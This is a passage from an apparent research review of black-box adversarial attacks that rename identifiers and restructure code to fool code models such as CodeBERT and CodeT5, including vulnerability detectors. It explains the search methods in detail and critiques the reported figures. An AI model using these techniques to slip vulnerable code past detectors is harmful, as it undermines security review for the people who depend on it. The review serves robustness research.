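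BeamAttack also renamed a smaller share of identifiers on average. This average seems to favour attacks that fail often, so it understates BeamAttack's advantage. Dividing the share by the success rate suggests that, against CodeBERT on BigCloneBench, a successful BeamAttack renamed about 40% of a program's identifiers and a successful ALERT attack about 60%. This assumes that the programs on which each attack succeeded had a typical number of identifiers.

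Du and colleagues didn't test the order of the groups and beam search separately, so it isn't clear how much each contributed to the improvement. Zeng and colleagues had found that ranking identifiers made almost no difference in WIR-Random, which suggests that beam search contributed more. Du and colleagues also chose the order before the attack, by running experiments on thousands of programs from the same test sets they used for half of the evaluation, and the query counts don't include those experiments. The three added datasets are a fairer test, and BeamAttack still had the higher success rate on all of them. However, *Iterative Generation of Adversarial Example for Deep Code Models* (2025) and *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* both rank it below ALERT.

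It is also easy to use fewer queries than ALERT. Against CodeBERT on BigCloneBench, ACCENT succeeded on 21.58% of programs with 196 queries, nearly matching BeamAttack's success rate with about a tenth of its queries. ACCENT had a higher success rate than BeamAttack and used fewer queries on both OWASP, where it succeeded on 31.10% of programs with 236 queries, and CodeSearchNet, where it succeeded on 64.85% with 36.

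ACCENT's altered programs were less similar to the originals than ALERT's on the two classification tasks, which is a reason to prefer names from CodeBERT for those tasks. But Du and colleagues found that ACCENT's programs were more similar to the originals on summarisation.

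## Learning from earlier queries, 2023 to 2025

In ALERT's greedy pass and in BeamAttack, the attacker gets a list of candidate names from CodeBERT and queries the victim on each one. The attacker uses the answers to choose which name to keep, but they have little influence on which names it tries. Some newer attacks also use the answers to choose which names to try. The aim is to skip names that are unlikely to work.

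RNNS (Representation Nearest Neighbor Search) is a 2023 attack by a group led by Jie Zhang, separate from the one behind MHM. Zhang's group wanted to predict how well a name would work without querying the victim model about it.

### How RNNS ranks variables

The attacker first replaces each variable with 16 fixed names of one to five characters and records the victim's probabilities each time. For a variable $v$ and a victim with $C$ possible labels, the ranking score is

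$$\text{uncertainty}(v) = \frac{1}{C} \sum_{i=1}^{C} \text{Var}(P_v^i),$$

where $P_v^i$ is the set of 16 probabilities for label $i$. Variables with high scores come first.

WIR-Random and ALERT measure how far the correct label's probability falls when the attacker hides a name. This score measures how much the probability depends on which new name the attacker picks, so it can rank variables differently. If all 16 names lower the probability from 0.90 to 0.60, the variable clearly matters, but the variance is zero, so the attack tries that variable last.

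The ranking is also more expensive, at 16 queries per variable compared with one for WIR-Random.

### How RNNS chooses the next names

The attacker collects all the variable names in a dataset of real code and uses an encoder to turn each one into a vector. The encoder is a separate model trained on CodeSearchNet, so this step needs no queries to the victim.

A new name may replace a variable's original name only if the cosine similarity between the two names' vectors is above 0.85 and the names differ in length by fewer than four characters.

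In each round, the attacker computes a search seed, a point in the same space as the names, and queries the victim on the 60 permitted names closest to it. In the first round, the seed is the original name's own vector. After that, it depends on which names have worked. Write $E(n)$ for the vector of a name $n$, $n_{cur}$ for the best name so far and $n_{pre}$ for the one it replaced. The attacker updates a running average of past changes,

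$$\Delta_{new} = (1 - \alpha)\,\Delta_{old} + \alpha\,[E(n_{cur}) - E(n_{pre})],$$

and adds it to the current best name's vector:

$$e_{seed} = E(n_{cur}) + \Delta_{new}.$$

Zhang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.2, so the latest change gets a weight of 20% and the older average gets 80%.

Here is an update with made-up vectors in two dimensions. The variable `num` is at (1.0, 0.0). In the first round, only `cnt`, at (0.9, 0.3), lowers the correct label's probability. The change from `num` to `cnt` is (−0.1, 0.3). There are no earlier changes, so the running average becomes a fifth of that, (−0.02, 0.06), and the seed is

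$$(0.9, 0.3) + (-0.02, 0.06) = (0.88, 0.36).$$

Suppose the permitted names include `sum` at (0.9, 0.2) and `size` at (0.8, 0.4). By cosine similarity, `cnt` is closer to `sum` (0.995) than to `size` (0.990). But the seed is closer to `size` (0.997) than to `sum` (0.986), because it has moved a little further in the direction that helped. An attacker with room for only one of the two names would therefore choose `size`.

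If `size` then becomes the best name, the latest change is (−0.1, 0.1). The running average becomes 0.8 × (−0.02, 0.06) + 0.2 × (−0.1, 0.1) = (−0.036, 0.068), which puts the next seed at (0.764, 0.468).

This works only if names with similar vectors have similar effects on the victim model. That is a reasonable assumption, but the encoder was trained on a different task, without any data on the victim's mistakes.

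RNNS also learns only from names that lower the correct label's probability. Until a new name for a variable sets a new low, the seed stays at the original name's vector, and Zhang and colleagues' printed algorithm selects the same 60 names in every round. An attacker could store the answers to avoid repeating those queries. After the first improvement, the algorithm updates the running average even when a round brings no further improvement, so the last change that helped gains weight and the seed still moves.

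The attacker spends up to six rounds on each variable before moving to the next, and stops as soon as the victim gives a wrong label. Including the ranking, this allows

$$16 + 6 \times 60 = 376$$

queries per variable, or 3,008 for a program with eight variables. MHM's limit in later experiments is 3,000, and ALERT's is about 2,808 for the same program. So if RNNS uses fewer queries, it has to do so by succeeding sooner, since its limit is no lower.

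### RNNS against MHM and ALERT

The 18 victims are CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5, each fine-tuned separately on six datasets. On three of the datasets, Java250, Python800 and C1000, the model has to identify which of 250, 800 or 1,000 programming problems a program solves. RNNS had the highest success rate against each of the 18 victims. It used the fewest queries against only eight, while MHM used the fewest against six and ALERT against four.

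These rows give the success rate, followed by the average number of queries. RNNS used the fewest queries in the first three rows but not in the last three.

| Task | Victim | ALERT | MHM | RNNS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone detection | CodeBERT | 28.67%; 2,155 | 39.66%; 972 | 46.50%; 666 |
| Vulnerability detection | CodeBERT | 52.29%; 1,080 | 50.51%; 862 | 69.18%; 588 |
| Python800 | CodeT5 | 52.84%; 777 | 36.95%; 1,127 | 69.07%; 662 |
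| Clone detection | GraphCodeBERT | 10.40%; 1,467 | 9.58%; 491 | 41.28%; 1,122 |
| Authorship attribution | CodeBERT | 34.98%; 683 | 64.70%; 775 | 73.39%; 1,030 |
| C1000 | CodeBERT | 53.50%; 525 | 59.75%; 341 | 72.96%; 538 |

Averaged over all 18 victims, RNNS succeeded on 68.2% of programs with 734 queries, MHM on 52.7% with 790, and ALERT on 49.8% with 1,021. RNNS succeeded much more often than the other two, and it used 28% fewer queries than ALERT but only 7% fewer than MHM. Zhang and colleagues conclude that RNNS beats both attacks "in all cases" for effectiveness and efficiency, but their results support this only for effectiveness.

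The average query counts may leave out failed attacks, so dividing them by the success rates may not give the number of queries per success. On clone detection, MHM failed on about 90% of programs against GraphCodeBERT and 60% against CodeBERT. Failures normally use the most queries, yet MHM averaged half as many queries against GraphCodeBERT as against CodeBERT. If the GraphCodeBERT average included failures that ran to a fixed limit, that limit could be at most 543 queries, well below MHM's average of 972 against CodeBERT. Either the settings differed between the two models, many failed attacks ended early, or the averages cover mainly successes.

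If the averages cover only successful attacks, the comparison is unfair to RNNS. Its average would include harder programs on which only it succeeded, and those probably took more queries.

Zhang and colleagues also argue that RNNS's high success rates don't come from using more queries, since the victim models that took the most queries weren't the ones it fooled most often. This evidence is inconclusive, because a model that is easy to fool produces both more successes and shorter searches, as in the 2023 comparison.

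A successful RNNS attack renamed about 3.6 variables on average, compared with 5.4 for MHM and 6.0 for ALERT. The new names differed in length from the originals by 2 to 2.5 characters, compared with 3.4 to 6.8 for MHM, though ALERT's differences were smaller than RNNS's against most victim models. Zhang and colleagues didn't ask anyone to judge the names. In one of their examples, RNNS fools the model by renaming `b` to `h`, which few reviewers would notice. But a name with a similar length and vector to the original isn't necessarily a sensible replacement.

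### Where RNNS's advantage comes from

RNNS differs from ALERT and MHM in its ranking, its supply of names and its use of past answers, and any of these could explain its higher success rate. Zhang and colleagues didn't run RNNS without the running average, or with 60 permitted names drawn at random in each round. Either experiment would have shown how much the seed contributes.

When Zhang and colleagues removed the limits on the length and similarity of substitute names, the success rate rose against all 18 victims and the average number of queries fell against 14 of them. On authorship attribution with CodeBERT, success rose from 73.39% to 91.74% and average queries fell from 1,030 to 448. Zhang and colleagues put the largest gain at 8.35%, but this one is 18.35 percentage points. On this task, changing which names were permitted affected the query count more than switching between RNNS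 and either of its rivals, so an attack can look efficient simply because it allows stranger names.

Zhang and colleagues also compared RNNS with two attacks designed for English text, giving all three the same names to choose from. One uses particle swarm optimisation, which moves a group of possible solutions towards the best ones found so far. It also learns from earlier queries, but it used 3,945 to 5,076 queries and its success rate was 6 to 28 percentage points lower than that of RNNS. The other reduces the number of queries with locality-sensitive hashing, which groups similar items. It used only 322 to 459 queries, about half as many as RNNS, but succeeded on 19% to 32% of programs, compared with 69% to 75% for RNNS. These results show that RNNS searches this set of names well, but not how much of its success comes from the seed and how much from the ranking.

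Zhang and colleagues then attacked the three CodeBERT models that Yang and colleagues had retrained on ALERT's examples:

| Retrained CodeBERT model | MHM | RNNS |
|---|---|---|
| Clone detection | 28.17%; 1,246 | 12.90%; 958 |
| Vulnerability detection | 92.23%; 284 | 95.37%; 282 |
| Authorship attribution | 43.26%; 1,026 | 51.88%; 1,524 |

RNNS fooled the retrained vulnerability detector on 95% of programs, compared with 69% for the ordinary CodeBERT in the main experiment, although the two models came from different groups. On clone detection, MHM succeeded more than twice as often as RNNS. According to the paper's introduction, RNNS beats the baselines on defended models by up to 32.07%, but its largest lead in these figures is 8.62 points.

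Retraining on RNNS's own examples worked better, but it protected the model much more against RNNS than against ALERT. On Java250, RNNS's success rate fell from 75.12% to 19.67%, while ALERT's fell only from 50.50% to 42.91%.

RNNS is a score-based attack that aims to cause any wrong answer. When Zhang and colleagues tried to make the model name a specific wrong author out of 66, the success rate was only 6.4%.

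### ITGen and Bayesian optimisation

The seed in RNNS depends on one variable at a time and ignores failed names. In *Iterative Generation of Adversarial Example for Deep Code Models*, Huang, Sun and Yan (2025) describe ITGen, which also uses failed attempts. They argue that earlier black-box attacks get stuck because those attacks replace identifiers one after another and make little use of information from failed attempts.

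ITGen represents each renamed version of a program as a bit vector, a list of zeros and ones. One simple way is to give every possible replacement its own bit, so two identifiers with three candidate names each take six bits. The vector 100 010 then means that the first identifier has its first candidate name and the second identifier has its second, while 000 000 is the original program. An attacker can then compare whole combinations of names and move between them by changing several identifiers at once.

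To choose among those combinations, ITGen uses an enhanced form of Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding a good solution when each trial is expensive. In general, it works like this:

1. Test a few versions on the victim and record the results.
2. Fit a statistical model that predicts the result for an untested version and estimates how uncertain that prediction is.
3. Use the predictions to pick the most promising untested version.
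4. Query the victim on it, add the result to the data and return to step 2.

The attacker uses the statistical model in place of the victim to evaluate thousands of versions without making a query. Only the version chosen in step 3 requires one.

The uncertainty matters because a version can be worth testing for two reasons: the model predicts a good result, or the model knows too little to rule one out. A common rule balances the two by choosing the version $x$ with the lowest value of

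$$\mu(x) - \kappa\,\sigma(x),$$

where $\mu(x)$ is the predicted probability of the correct label, $\sigma(x)$ is the uncertainty and $\kappa$ sets how much the attacker values exploration.

As an example, suppose the model is a Gaussian process, a common choice, which assumes that similar inputs give similar results. Before any queries, it predicts a probability of 0.80 for every version, with an uncertainty of 0.10. The attacker tests one version and gets 0.60. Version A shares most of its names with the tested one, so the model gives the two a correlation of 0.9 and predicts

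$$0.80 + 0.9 \times (0.60 - 0.80) = 0.62,$$

with an uncertainty of only 0.044. Version B has almost nothing in common with the tested one, so its correlation is 0.1. Its prediction is 0.78, with an uncertainty of 0.099.

With $\kappa = 1$, A scores 0.58 and B scores 0.68, so the attacker tests A. With $\kappa = 3$, A scores 0.49 and B scores 0.48, so the attacker tests B. If A turns out badly, the model also predicts worse results for versions like A, so a failed attempt can save later queries.

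A program with 8 identifiers and 30 candidates for each has about 853 billion versions, so the attacker can't score them all, even with a fast model fitted to earlier query results, and has to use an approximate search for the best score. Fitting the model also takes computing time that a query count doesn't include. The method saves queries only if the model learns something useful from at most a few hundred results.

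Huang, Sun and Yan tested ITGen on nine code models, covering classification and text generation. They report success rates that were on average 47.98% higher than ALERT's and 69.70% higher than BeamAttack's. These are presumably relative gains, so if ALERT succeeded on 40% of programs, for example, ITGen would succeed on about 59%.

If both gains compare overall averages, they imply that BeamAttack succeeded about 87% as often as ALERT. Du and colleagues had found BeamAttack ahead of ALERT in all 18 of their experiments, so BeamAttack's weaker results in the comparison with ITGen may explain part of ITGen's larger margin over it.

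The abstract says that Bayesian optimisation makes ITGen efficient, but it gives figures only for success. *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* independently supports the efficiency claim, reporting that ITGen needed fewer queries than ALERT and BeamAttack on clone detection. It shows this only in a normalised chart without counts, so neither source gives the number of queries ITGen uses per program.

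### Taking the attacks apart

An attack combines a source of names, a ranking and a search, so comparing RNNS with ALERT can't show which part accounts for the difference in their results. Wen, Hu and colleagues separated the parts and recombined them in *Variable Renaming-Based Adversarial Test Generation for Code Model* (2025). Two of the researchers, Qiang Hu and Yves Le Traon, had also worked on RNNS.

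Their benchmark has three sources of names:

- **Token-based names** come from CodeBERT, as in ALERT, with up to 30 for each variable.
- **Code-based names** also come from CodeBERT, but the attacker considers up to 500 and keeps the 90 that change the vector for the whole program least.
- **Random names** are strings of random characters, such as `IXSfZ`.

Wen and colleagues combined these with seven search methods and several ways of ranking variables. They attacked CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5 on each of authorship attribution, clone detection, vulnerability detection and Java250, for a total of 12 victim models.

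One of the seven searches is labeled "RNNS" but uses only the ranking from the attack described above, followed by an ordinary greedy search without the seed. The benchmark therefore can't show whether RNNS's way of learning from past answers helps.

### The benchmark's query counts

The published query counts look impossible. MHM, for example, averages 177,469 queries per program, although it runs for at most 100 iterations. The most likely explanation is that Wen and colleagues multiplied the averages by 100, as they did to turn success rates into percentages.

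The authorship results make it almost certain that the published averages were multiplied by 100. CodeBERT classified 109 of the 132 test programs correctly, so those 109 are the programs to attack. The published average for greedy search is 46,172.48, and multiplying it by 109 gives 5,032,800 after rounding, which is a multiple of 100. The same calculation gives a multiple of 100 for every other search on CodeBERT, and for every search on GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5 with their own numbers of programs. It is very unlikely that all 24 averages would fit this pattern by chance. Dividing by 100 gives MHM an average of 2,242 queries per program on CodeBERT, which is below its usual limit of 3,000.

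The calculation also suggests that the averages include failed attacks, even though Wen and colleagues define the count as the queries used to generate successful examples. It works with the 109 programs attacked but not with the 37 on which greedy search succeeded. Dividing by the success rate is therefore valid.

These are the corrected averages over the 12 victims. All the searches use token-based names except the last row, which uses random strings:

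| Search | Success rate | Average queries | Queries per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 45.14% | 249 | 552 |
| Greedy with RNNS's ranking | 45.76% | 263 | 575 |
| PWVS | 46.13% | 314 | 681 |
| Beam search, two versions kept | 46.10% | 439 | 953 |
| CodeAttack | 46.03% | 1,346 | 2,924 |
| Genetic algorithm | 49.28% | 1,552 | 3,149 |
| MHM | 38.00% | 1,775 | 4,670 |
| Random renaming | 26.19% | 8 | 31 |

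PWVS is a greedy search that recalculates how much each variable matters after every replacement. CodeAttack's search is also greedy but limits how much the program may change.

The genetic algorithm had the highest success rate, but it beat greedy search by only 4 percentage points and used over six times as many queries. Each additional success took about 31,500 queries. Keeping two versions in a beam search added about 1 percentage point and used 76% more queries, which suggests that beam search alone doesn't explain much of BeamAttack's lead over ALERT.

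Random renaming succeeded on about a quarter of programs with only eight queries, apparently by trying one name for each variable. It used far fewer queries per success than any other attack, but this measure doesn't reflect how many programs an attack can fool or what the names look like.

### Names, rankings and combinations

Changing the source of names had a larger effect on greedy search than changing the search algorithm did. Three developers also judged whether the names looked abnormal, using three authorship programs from each search. The last column averages the rates at which they spotted the changes:

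| Names used in greedy search | Success rate | Average queries | Spotted by developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 45.68% | 61 | 98% |
| Token-based | 45.14% | 249 | 8% |
| Code-based | 50.98% | 344 | 28% |

Wen and colleagues recommend code-based names, but the developers spotted these more than three times as often as token-based names. The higher success rate of code-based names could also come partly from the longer list, since the attacker keeps up to 90 names instead of 30. Token-based names come from the same method as ALERT's, and the developers judged them much less harshly than GPT-4 did in *Evaluate-and-Purify*. However, the sample is small and covers only one task.

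Random names used the fewest queries of the three, but their success rate on clone detection was lower than their average. They worked on only 3.72% of programs in that task, compared with 15.16% for token-based names.

Ranking the variables mattered less, as Zeng and colleagues had found. In beam search with token-based names, putting the variables in random order gave a success rate of 45.88% with 514 queries. Ranking them by hiding each name gave 46.10% with 439 queries, and RNNS's method of trying a fixed set of names gave 46.55% with 460. These two rankings saved 10% to 15% of the queries and hardly changed the success rate. Repeating RNNS's ranking after every replacement raised the success rate only to 47.39% and took 1,615 queries, more than three times as many as random order.

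Ranking therefore probably does not explain much of the lead over ALERT that the RNNS paper reports. RNNS's larger supply of names and its repeated rounds of search are more likely explanations.

Wen and colleagues also combined the search methods in pairs. The best pair, the genetic algorithm and their version of RNNS with code-based names, succeeded on 61.41% of programs on average, compared with 47.78% for ALERT. The advertised gain over ALERT of 22.57 percentage points is the largest they found, on authorship attribution, where success rose from 52.07% to 74.64%.

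Only part of that gain comes from a better choice of searches. In ALERT, the genetic algorithm starts from the result of the greedy pass, so a poor start can hold it back. ALERT did slightly worse in the benchmark than the genetic algorithm alone. Wen and colleagues' pairs search separately and appear to count a success if either search finds one, so adding the second search cannot lower the success rate. The winning pair reached 56.17% with token-based names, so code-based names contributed about 5 of the 13.6 points by which the winner beat ALERT.

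Wen and colleagues give no query counts for the pairs, but adding the separate averages gives an upper limit. With code-based names, the RNNS search averaged 362 queries and the genetic algorithm 1,520, so running both on every program would take about 1,880 queries per program, or 3,060 per success. The RNNS search alone succeeded on 51.70% of programs and needed about 700 queries per success. Skipping the genetic algorithm when the RNNS search succeeds would lower the pair's total, but most of the queries would still be used on programs where the RNNS search failed.

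An attacker can also reuse examples made for another model instead of searching on the victim. Among the three pre-trained models, reused examples changed the new victim's answer for roughly 15% of the programs it had classified correctly. Wen and colleagues also tried examples on ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, and report that those from the genetic algorithm with code-based names fooled it 42% of the time. However, they sampled only ten examples for each attack and source model, and they asked ChatGPT whether two pieces of code had the same author, which was not the question the original victims answered.

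### Using the victim's attention

An attacker who can see inside the model can rank identifiers without a separate query for each one. In *AACEGEN*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed using the victim model's attention weights to find the parts of a program that matter most to its prediction, and exploring those parts first. They aimed to reduce the number of both model runs and unnatural changes.

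A single run of a Transformer produces attention weights for every token in a program. But ranking identifiers is a small part of most searches, and Wen and colleagues' results suggest that a better order alone won't save many queries. To save more, the attacker would have to use the weights to skip some identifiers altogether. The weights also don't show how renaming an identifier would change the model's answer.

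AACEGEN renames identifiers but also changes other parts of a program, using a library of changes meant to preserve what the program does. It limits how many changes the attacker can make. Li and colleagues report that it outperformed three baselines on nine combinations of task and model. Even a result for renaming alone wouldn't be directly comparable with those for RNNS or ITGen, because AACEGEN needs more access to the model. RNNS needs only class probabilities, while AACEGEN needs attention weights, which a service that returns only answers doesn't reveal. An attacker on such a service would have to use attention weights from a surrogate model and hope that the victim model attends to the same parts of the code.

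## Renaming combined with structural edits, 2023 to 2026

A renaming attack does not change a program's loops, conditions or statement order. If no available name changes the model's answer, the attack fails after a full search. From 2023, several groups added structural edits like those in StyleTransfer, such as changing the type of a loop or inserting dead code.

Adding structural edits to renaming could raise or lower the average number of queries. The attacker has more versions of each program to test, but can also succeed early on a program where renaming alone would fail, and failed searches take the most queries. Structural edits alone did poorly in the comparison by Du and colleagues, so the newer attacks combine them with renaming.

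### How CODA narrows the search

*Code Difference Guided Adversarial Example Generation for Deep Code Models*, by Tian, Chen and Jin, presents CODA, an attack that uses programs that do a different job from the target program and already get the label the attacker wants. The attacker makes the target look more like one of these programs without changing what the target does, and the model may then give the target the same label.

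In one example, a C function sorts an array, and CodeBERT labels it `sort` with 96.52% probability. The reference program checks for palindromes and uses `while` loops and the names `t` and `len`. The attacker rewrites the sorting function's `for` loops as `while` loops and renames `a` to `t` and `n` to `len`. The function still sorts, but the model now labels it `palindrome` with 90.88% probability. ALERT and CARROT both failed on this function.

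This reference program offers only two new names, compared with thousands in a general vocabulary. A single reference program might not contain the right names, however, so the full attack uses 64:

1. Query the victim on the original program and note the second most likely label.
2. Sample 256 programs with that label from the victim's training set, using only programs the victim classifies correctly.
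3. Hide all the names, compare the programs with the target using CodeBERT's vectors, and keep the 64 most similar.
4. Make 64 restructured versions of the target and keep the one most similar to the reference programs.
5. Rename the target's identifiers to names from the reference programs, starting with the pairs closest in meaning. Query the victim after each renaming, and stop when it gives a wrong label.

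In step 4, the attacker applies each structural rule with a probability equal to the new form's share in the reference programs. If those programs contain 30 `while` loops and 10 `for` loops, each `for` loop in the target has a 75% chance of becoming a `while` loop.

RNNS and ITGen use the victim model's outputs to choose the next names. CODA uses them only to decide when to stop, so after the first query the attacker needs labels but not probabilities. CODA can therefore reduce queries only by starting with a better list of names, and that list can still be long. If the reference programs supply 300 usable names and the target has 8 identifiers, there are 2,400 pairs to try, not far below ALERT's limit of about 2,808 queries.

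Step 2 also needs the victim model's outputs on training programs. Running the victim once on each of Devign's 21,854 training functions would add about 12 queries for each of the roughly 1,742 functions attacked. Tian and colleagues count the model runs used to generate examples from a target program, and don't mention these earlier runs in their definition. An attacker without the training set would also need other labelled programs to replace it.

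### CODA against ALERT and CARROT

CODA had the highest success rate on all five tasks. Each cell gives the result for CodeBERT, then GraphCodeBERT:

| Task | CARROT | ALERT | CODA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability detection | 33.72%; 37.40% | 53.62%; 76.95% | 89.58%; 94.72% |
| Clone detection | 20.78%; 3.50% | 27.79%; 7.96% | 44.65%; 27.37% |
| Authorship attribution | 44.44%; 31.68% | 35.78%; 61.47% | 79.05%; 92.00% |
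| Open Judge problems | 44.15%; 42.76% | 10.04%; 11.22% | 56.74%; 57.44% |
| Type of defect | 71.59%; 79.08% | 65.15%; 75.87% | 95.18%; 96.58% |

All six ALERT results in the first three rows match those in its original paper to two decimal places. Tian and colleagues say they averaged every experiment over ten runs, but ten new runs would be unlikely to reproduce all six numbers exactly, so they probably reused the published ones. This matters most for authorship attribution, where their CodeBERT classified 90.35% of the test programs correctly and the one in the ALERT paper about 83%. The two attacks were apparently tested on different victim models.

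Tian and colleagues report CODA's query counts only relative to those of other attacks. For every 100 model runs by ALERT, CODA made about 21 against CodeBERT, 25 against GraphCodeBERT and 30 against CodeT5. For every 100 by CARROT, it made about 34, 66 and 47 against the same three models. Tian and colleagues describe CARROT as guided by gradients, so some of its runs may not be black-box queries.

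Because CODA also succeeded more often, its advantage per success is larger. On CodeBERT it needed roughly a ninth of ALERT's queries per success, assuming the averages include failed attacks. Its proportional saving in time was smaller. The experiments took 197 hours with CODA, 291 with CARROT and 375 with ALERT, so CODA took 47% less time than ALERT. CODA also spends time finding and comparing reference programs, which requires no queries.

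Most of CODA's lead over ALERT comes from its choice of names. On CodeBERT, averaged over the five tasks, CODA succeeded on 73.04% of programs and ALERT on 38.48%, a gap of about 35 points. Without structural edits, CODA still succeeded on 62.73%, so renaming accounts for about 24 of those points. Success fell to 30.83% when Tian and colleagues picked the reference programs at random, which shows that the attack depends heavily on which programs the names come from.

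Narrowing the search too far also lowers the success rate. Against CodeBERT, CODA succeeded on 28.08% of programs with one reference program, 61.07% with 16, and 76.38% with 128, which is slightly more than with the usual 64. More reference programs give CODA more names to try, but Tian and colleagues don't report query counts for these settings.

CODA's structural edits alone fooled CodeBERT on 35.14% of programs. This version of the attack appears to test only one candidate per program, the restructured program left after step 4. If so, it needs only about three queries per success.

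### HogVul's particle swarm

In CODA, the attacker finishes the structural edits before renaming anything. *HogVul* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), an attack on vulnerability detectors, alternates between renaming and structural edits. (A different Yang and colleagues built ALERT.) It searches for names using particle swarm optimisation, with up to 20 rounds and 20 particles, each holding a complete set of new names. If one particle renames `copied` to `read_bytes` and another lowers the correct label's probability more with `total_read`, the first becomes more likely to switch to `total_read`. When the swarm stops improving, the attacker edits control structures in the best version, then returns to renaming. Testing all 20 particles once in each of 20 rounds would take 400 queries, plus those for the structural edits.

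Across three datasets and three victim models, HogVul succeeded on an average of 87.5% of programs, compared with 61.1% for ALERT and 62.2% for DIP, which inserts dead code. HogVul also had the highest success rate per query in six of nine cases. The longer version of *HogVul* describes this measure as the success rate divided by the average queries "required per successful attack", which could leave out queries used in failed attacks. A test on Devign is better evidence because it gave each attack the same total budget of 5,000, 10,000 or 30,000 queries. The researchers report that HogVul attacked the most programs at every budget and had a clearly higher success rate than ALERT or DIP.

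The advantage over the best renaming attacks is less clear. On Devign with CodeT5, HogVul reached 97.28%, while ITGen, which changes only names, reached 96.25% according to its own paper. The gap was wider on CodeBERT, where HogVul reached 87.79% and ITGen 76.07%. *HogVul* reports 89.71% for the same dataset and victim in its main results and doesn't explain the difference.

### Strike's language-model rewrites

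CODA can use only the structures it finds in its reference programs, and it can't attack summarisation, because summaries have no opposite label. Duan, Lin and colleagues designed Strike, the attack in *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models*, to avoid both limits. The attacker uses a language model to rewrite small blocks of the target program. The rewrites add harmless lines, then change the form of control structures, then reorder independent statements. The attacker discards rewrites that don't parse, prefers those most similar to the original, and tests combinations on the victim. If no combination works, the attacker takes the best version and renames its identifiers greedily.

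Duan and colleagues compared Strike with four earlier attacks. Not every attack could run on every task. These are the success rates, averaged over CodeBERT, CodeGPT and CodeT5:

| Attack | Clone detection | Vulnerability detection | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike | 35.50% | 98.54% | 73.51% |
| CODA | 24.55% | 93.32% | not tested |
| ITGen | 20.65% | not tested | not tested |
| ALERT | 17.85% | 63.10% | 48.44% |
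| BeamAttack | 14.16% | not tested | 37.26% |

The published average for ALERT on vulnerability detection is 61.10%, but its three results average 63.10%.

Strike succeeded most often on every task, but it used the fewest queries only on summarisation. On clone detection, ITGen and CODA used fewer queries than Strike, while BeamAttack and ALERT used more. On vulnerability detection, ALERT used the fewest and CODA the most. Duan and colleagues conclude that ALERT has weaker results and higher overhead on all tasks, but their query counts for vulnerability detection contradict the claim about overhead.

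The published figures give query counts for Strike's rivals only on a normalised scale, so readers can't calculate the rivals' queries per success. Based on the success rates, ITGen needs fewer queries per success than Strike on clone detection if it uses less than 58% as many queries per program. The threshold is 69% for CODA on clone detection and 64% for ALERT on vulnerability detection.

Strike's own counts are available, and they include failed attacks:

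| Task | Victim | Success rate | Average queries | Queries per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone detection | CodeBERT | 41.98% | 906 | 2,158 |
| Clone detection | CodeGPT | 32.45% | 932 | 2,873 |
| Vulnerability detection | CodeBERT | 98.88% | 1,505 | 1,522 |
| Vulnerability detection | CodeGPT | 98.82% | 1,409 | 1,426 |
| Summarisation | CodeBERT | 89.98% | 155 | 173 |
| Summarisation | CodeGPT | 66.31% | 241 | 364 |

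ACCENT only renames identifiers, and its results against CodeBERT in the experiments by Du and colleagues work out at about 56 queries per success, which is fewer than even the low counts for summarisation. Duan and colleagues didn't include ACCENT.

These averages leave out the requests to the language model that writes the structural edits. Strike made an average of 5.4 requests per program for clone detection, 3.7 for vulnerability detection and 4.2 for summarisation, and each request returned ten rewrites. These requests are few compared with hundreds of victim queries, but each goes to OpenChat-3.5, a much larger model than any of the three victims. The reported running times include these requests.

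### Conflicting results on vulnerability detection

Tian and colleagues found that CODA made fewer queries than ALERT on every task, but in Duan and colleagues' comparison it made the most queries on vulnerability detection, so its narrower search evidently doesn't guarantee a low count. Duan and colleagues also tested CODA and Strike on a newer model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, where CODA succeeded on 96.18% of programs with 1,549 queries and Strike on 99.96% with 806.

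Duan and colleagues say they used Juliet, but their main results may come from Devign, the dataset Tian and colleagues used. If so, different datasets don't explain the conflict. The training, validation and test sets have exactly the same sizes in both papers, and CodeBERT's accuracy is 63.76% in both. ALERT's success rate in Duan's experiment also looks too high for Juliet. It fooled CodeBERT on 50.49% of programs, close to its original result on Devign, but it almost never worked when Du and colleagues tested it on Juliet.

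This uncertainty also affects the evidence that Strike's edits are safe. That evidence matters because a language model can make mistakes when it rewrites a loop. In automatic checks of the code's form, 99.58% of renamings and 92.64% of control-structure rewrites passed. Most of the remaining rewrites were too hard to verify, and 1.83% failed.

Duan and colleagues also report that they compiled and ran about 88% of the vulnerability detection programs, and that over 98% of those gave the same outcome before and after the attack. Running the code is possible for Juliet, which is made of complete test programs, but would be much harder for single functions from FFmpeg and QEMU. It is unclear which programs they ran.

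People also disagree about how natural structural attacks look. Four participants in Tian's study gave CODA and ALERT similar scores, about 4.5 out of 5, but twelve participants in Duan's study rated CODA lower than the other attacks. Duan and colleagues suggest that editing code to resemble another program can disrupt the code's original structure and indentation.

### How much renaming still contributes

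Duan and colleagues removed parts of Strike to see how much each contributed. These success rates are averages over the three tasks:

| Victim | Full Strike | Without structural edits | Without renaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 76.95% | 63.04% | 28.89% |
| CodeGPT | 65.86% | 53.23% | 29.31% |
| CodeT5 | 64.74% | 48.38% | 37.52% |

On CodeBERT, the attack lost 14 points without the structural edits and 48 without renaming. Renaming also mattered more than the structural edits on the other two victim models, although the difference was smaller on CodeT5.

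Strike's renaming stage alone also beat ALERT, succeeding on 54.9% of programs on average over all three victims and tasks, compared with 43.1% for ALERT and 69.2% for full Strike. So nearly half of Strike's lead over ALERT comes from better renaming. As with CODA, comparing the full attack with a renaming attack overstates what the structural edits add.

The ablation doesn't report query counts, so it can't show whether structural edits save queries overall. Replacing OpenChat-3.5 with GPT-5-nano gives some indication, because it changes only the model that writes the structural edits. On vulnerability detection with CodeGPT as the victim, the average number of queries fell from 1,409 to 332, while the success rate fell from 98.82% to 91.54%. Queries fell from 698 to 338 with CodeT5 but hardly changed with CodeBERT (1,505 to 1,465). Better rewrites can therefore save many queries on some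 victim models, but the savings depend on a model whose calls aren't included in the query count.

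## Greedy composition and attacks on large language models, 2025 to 2026

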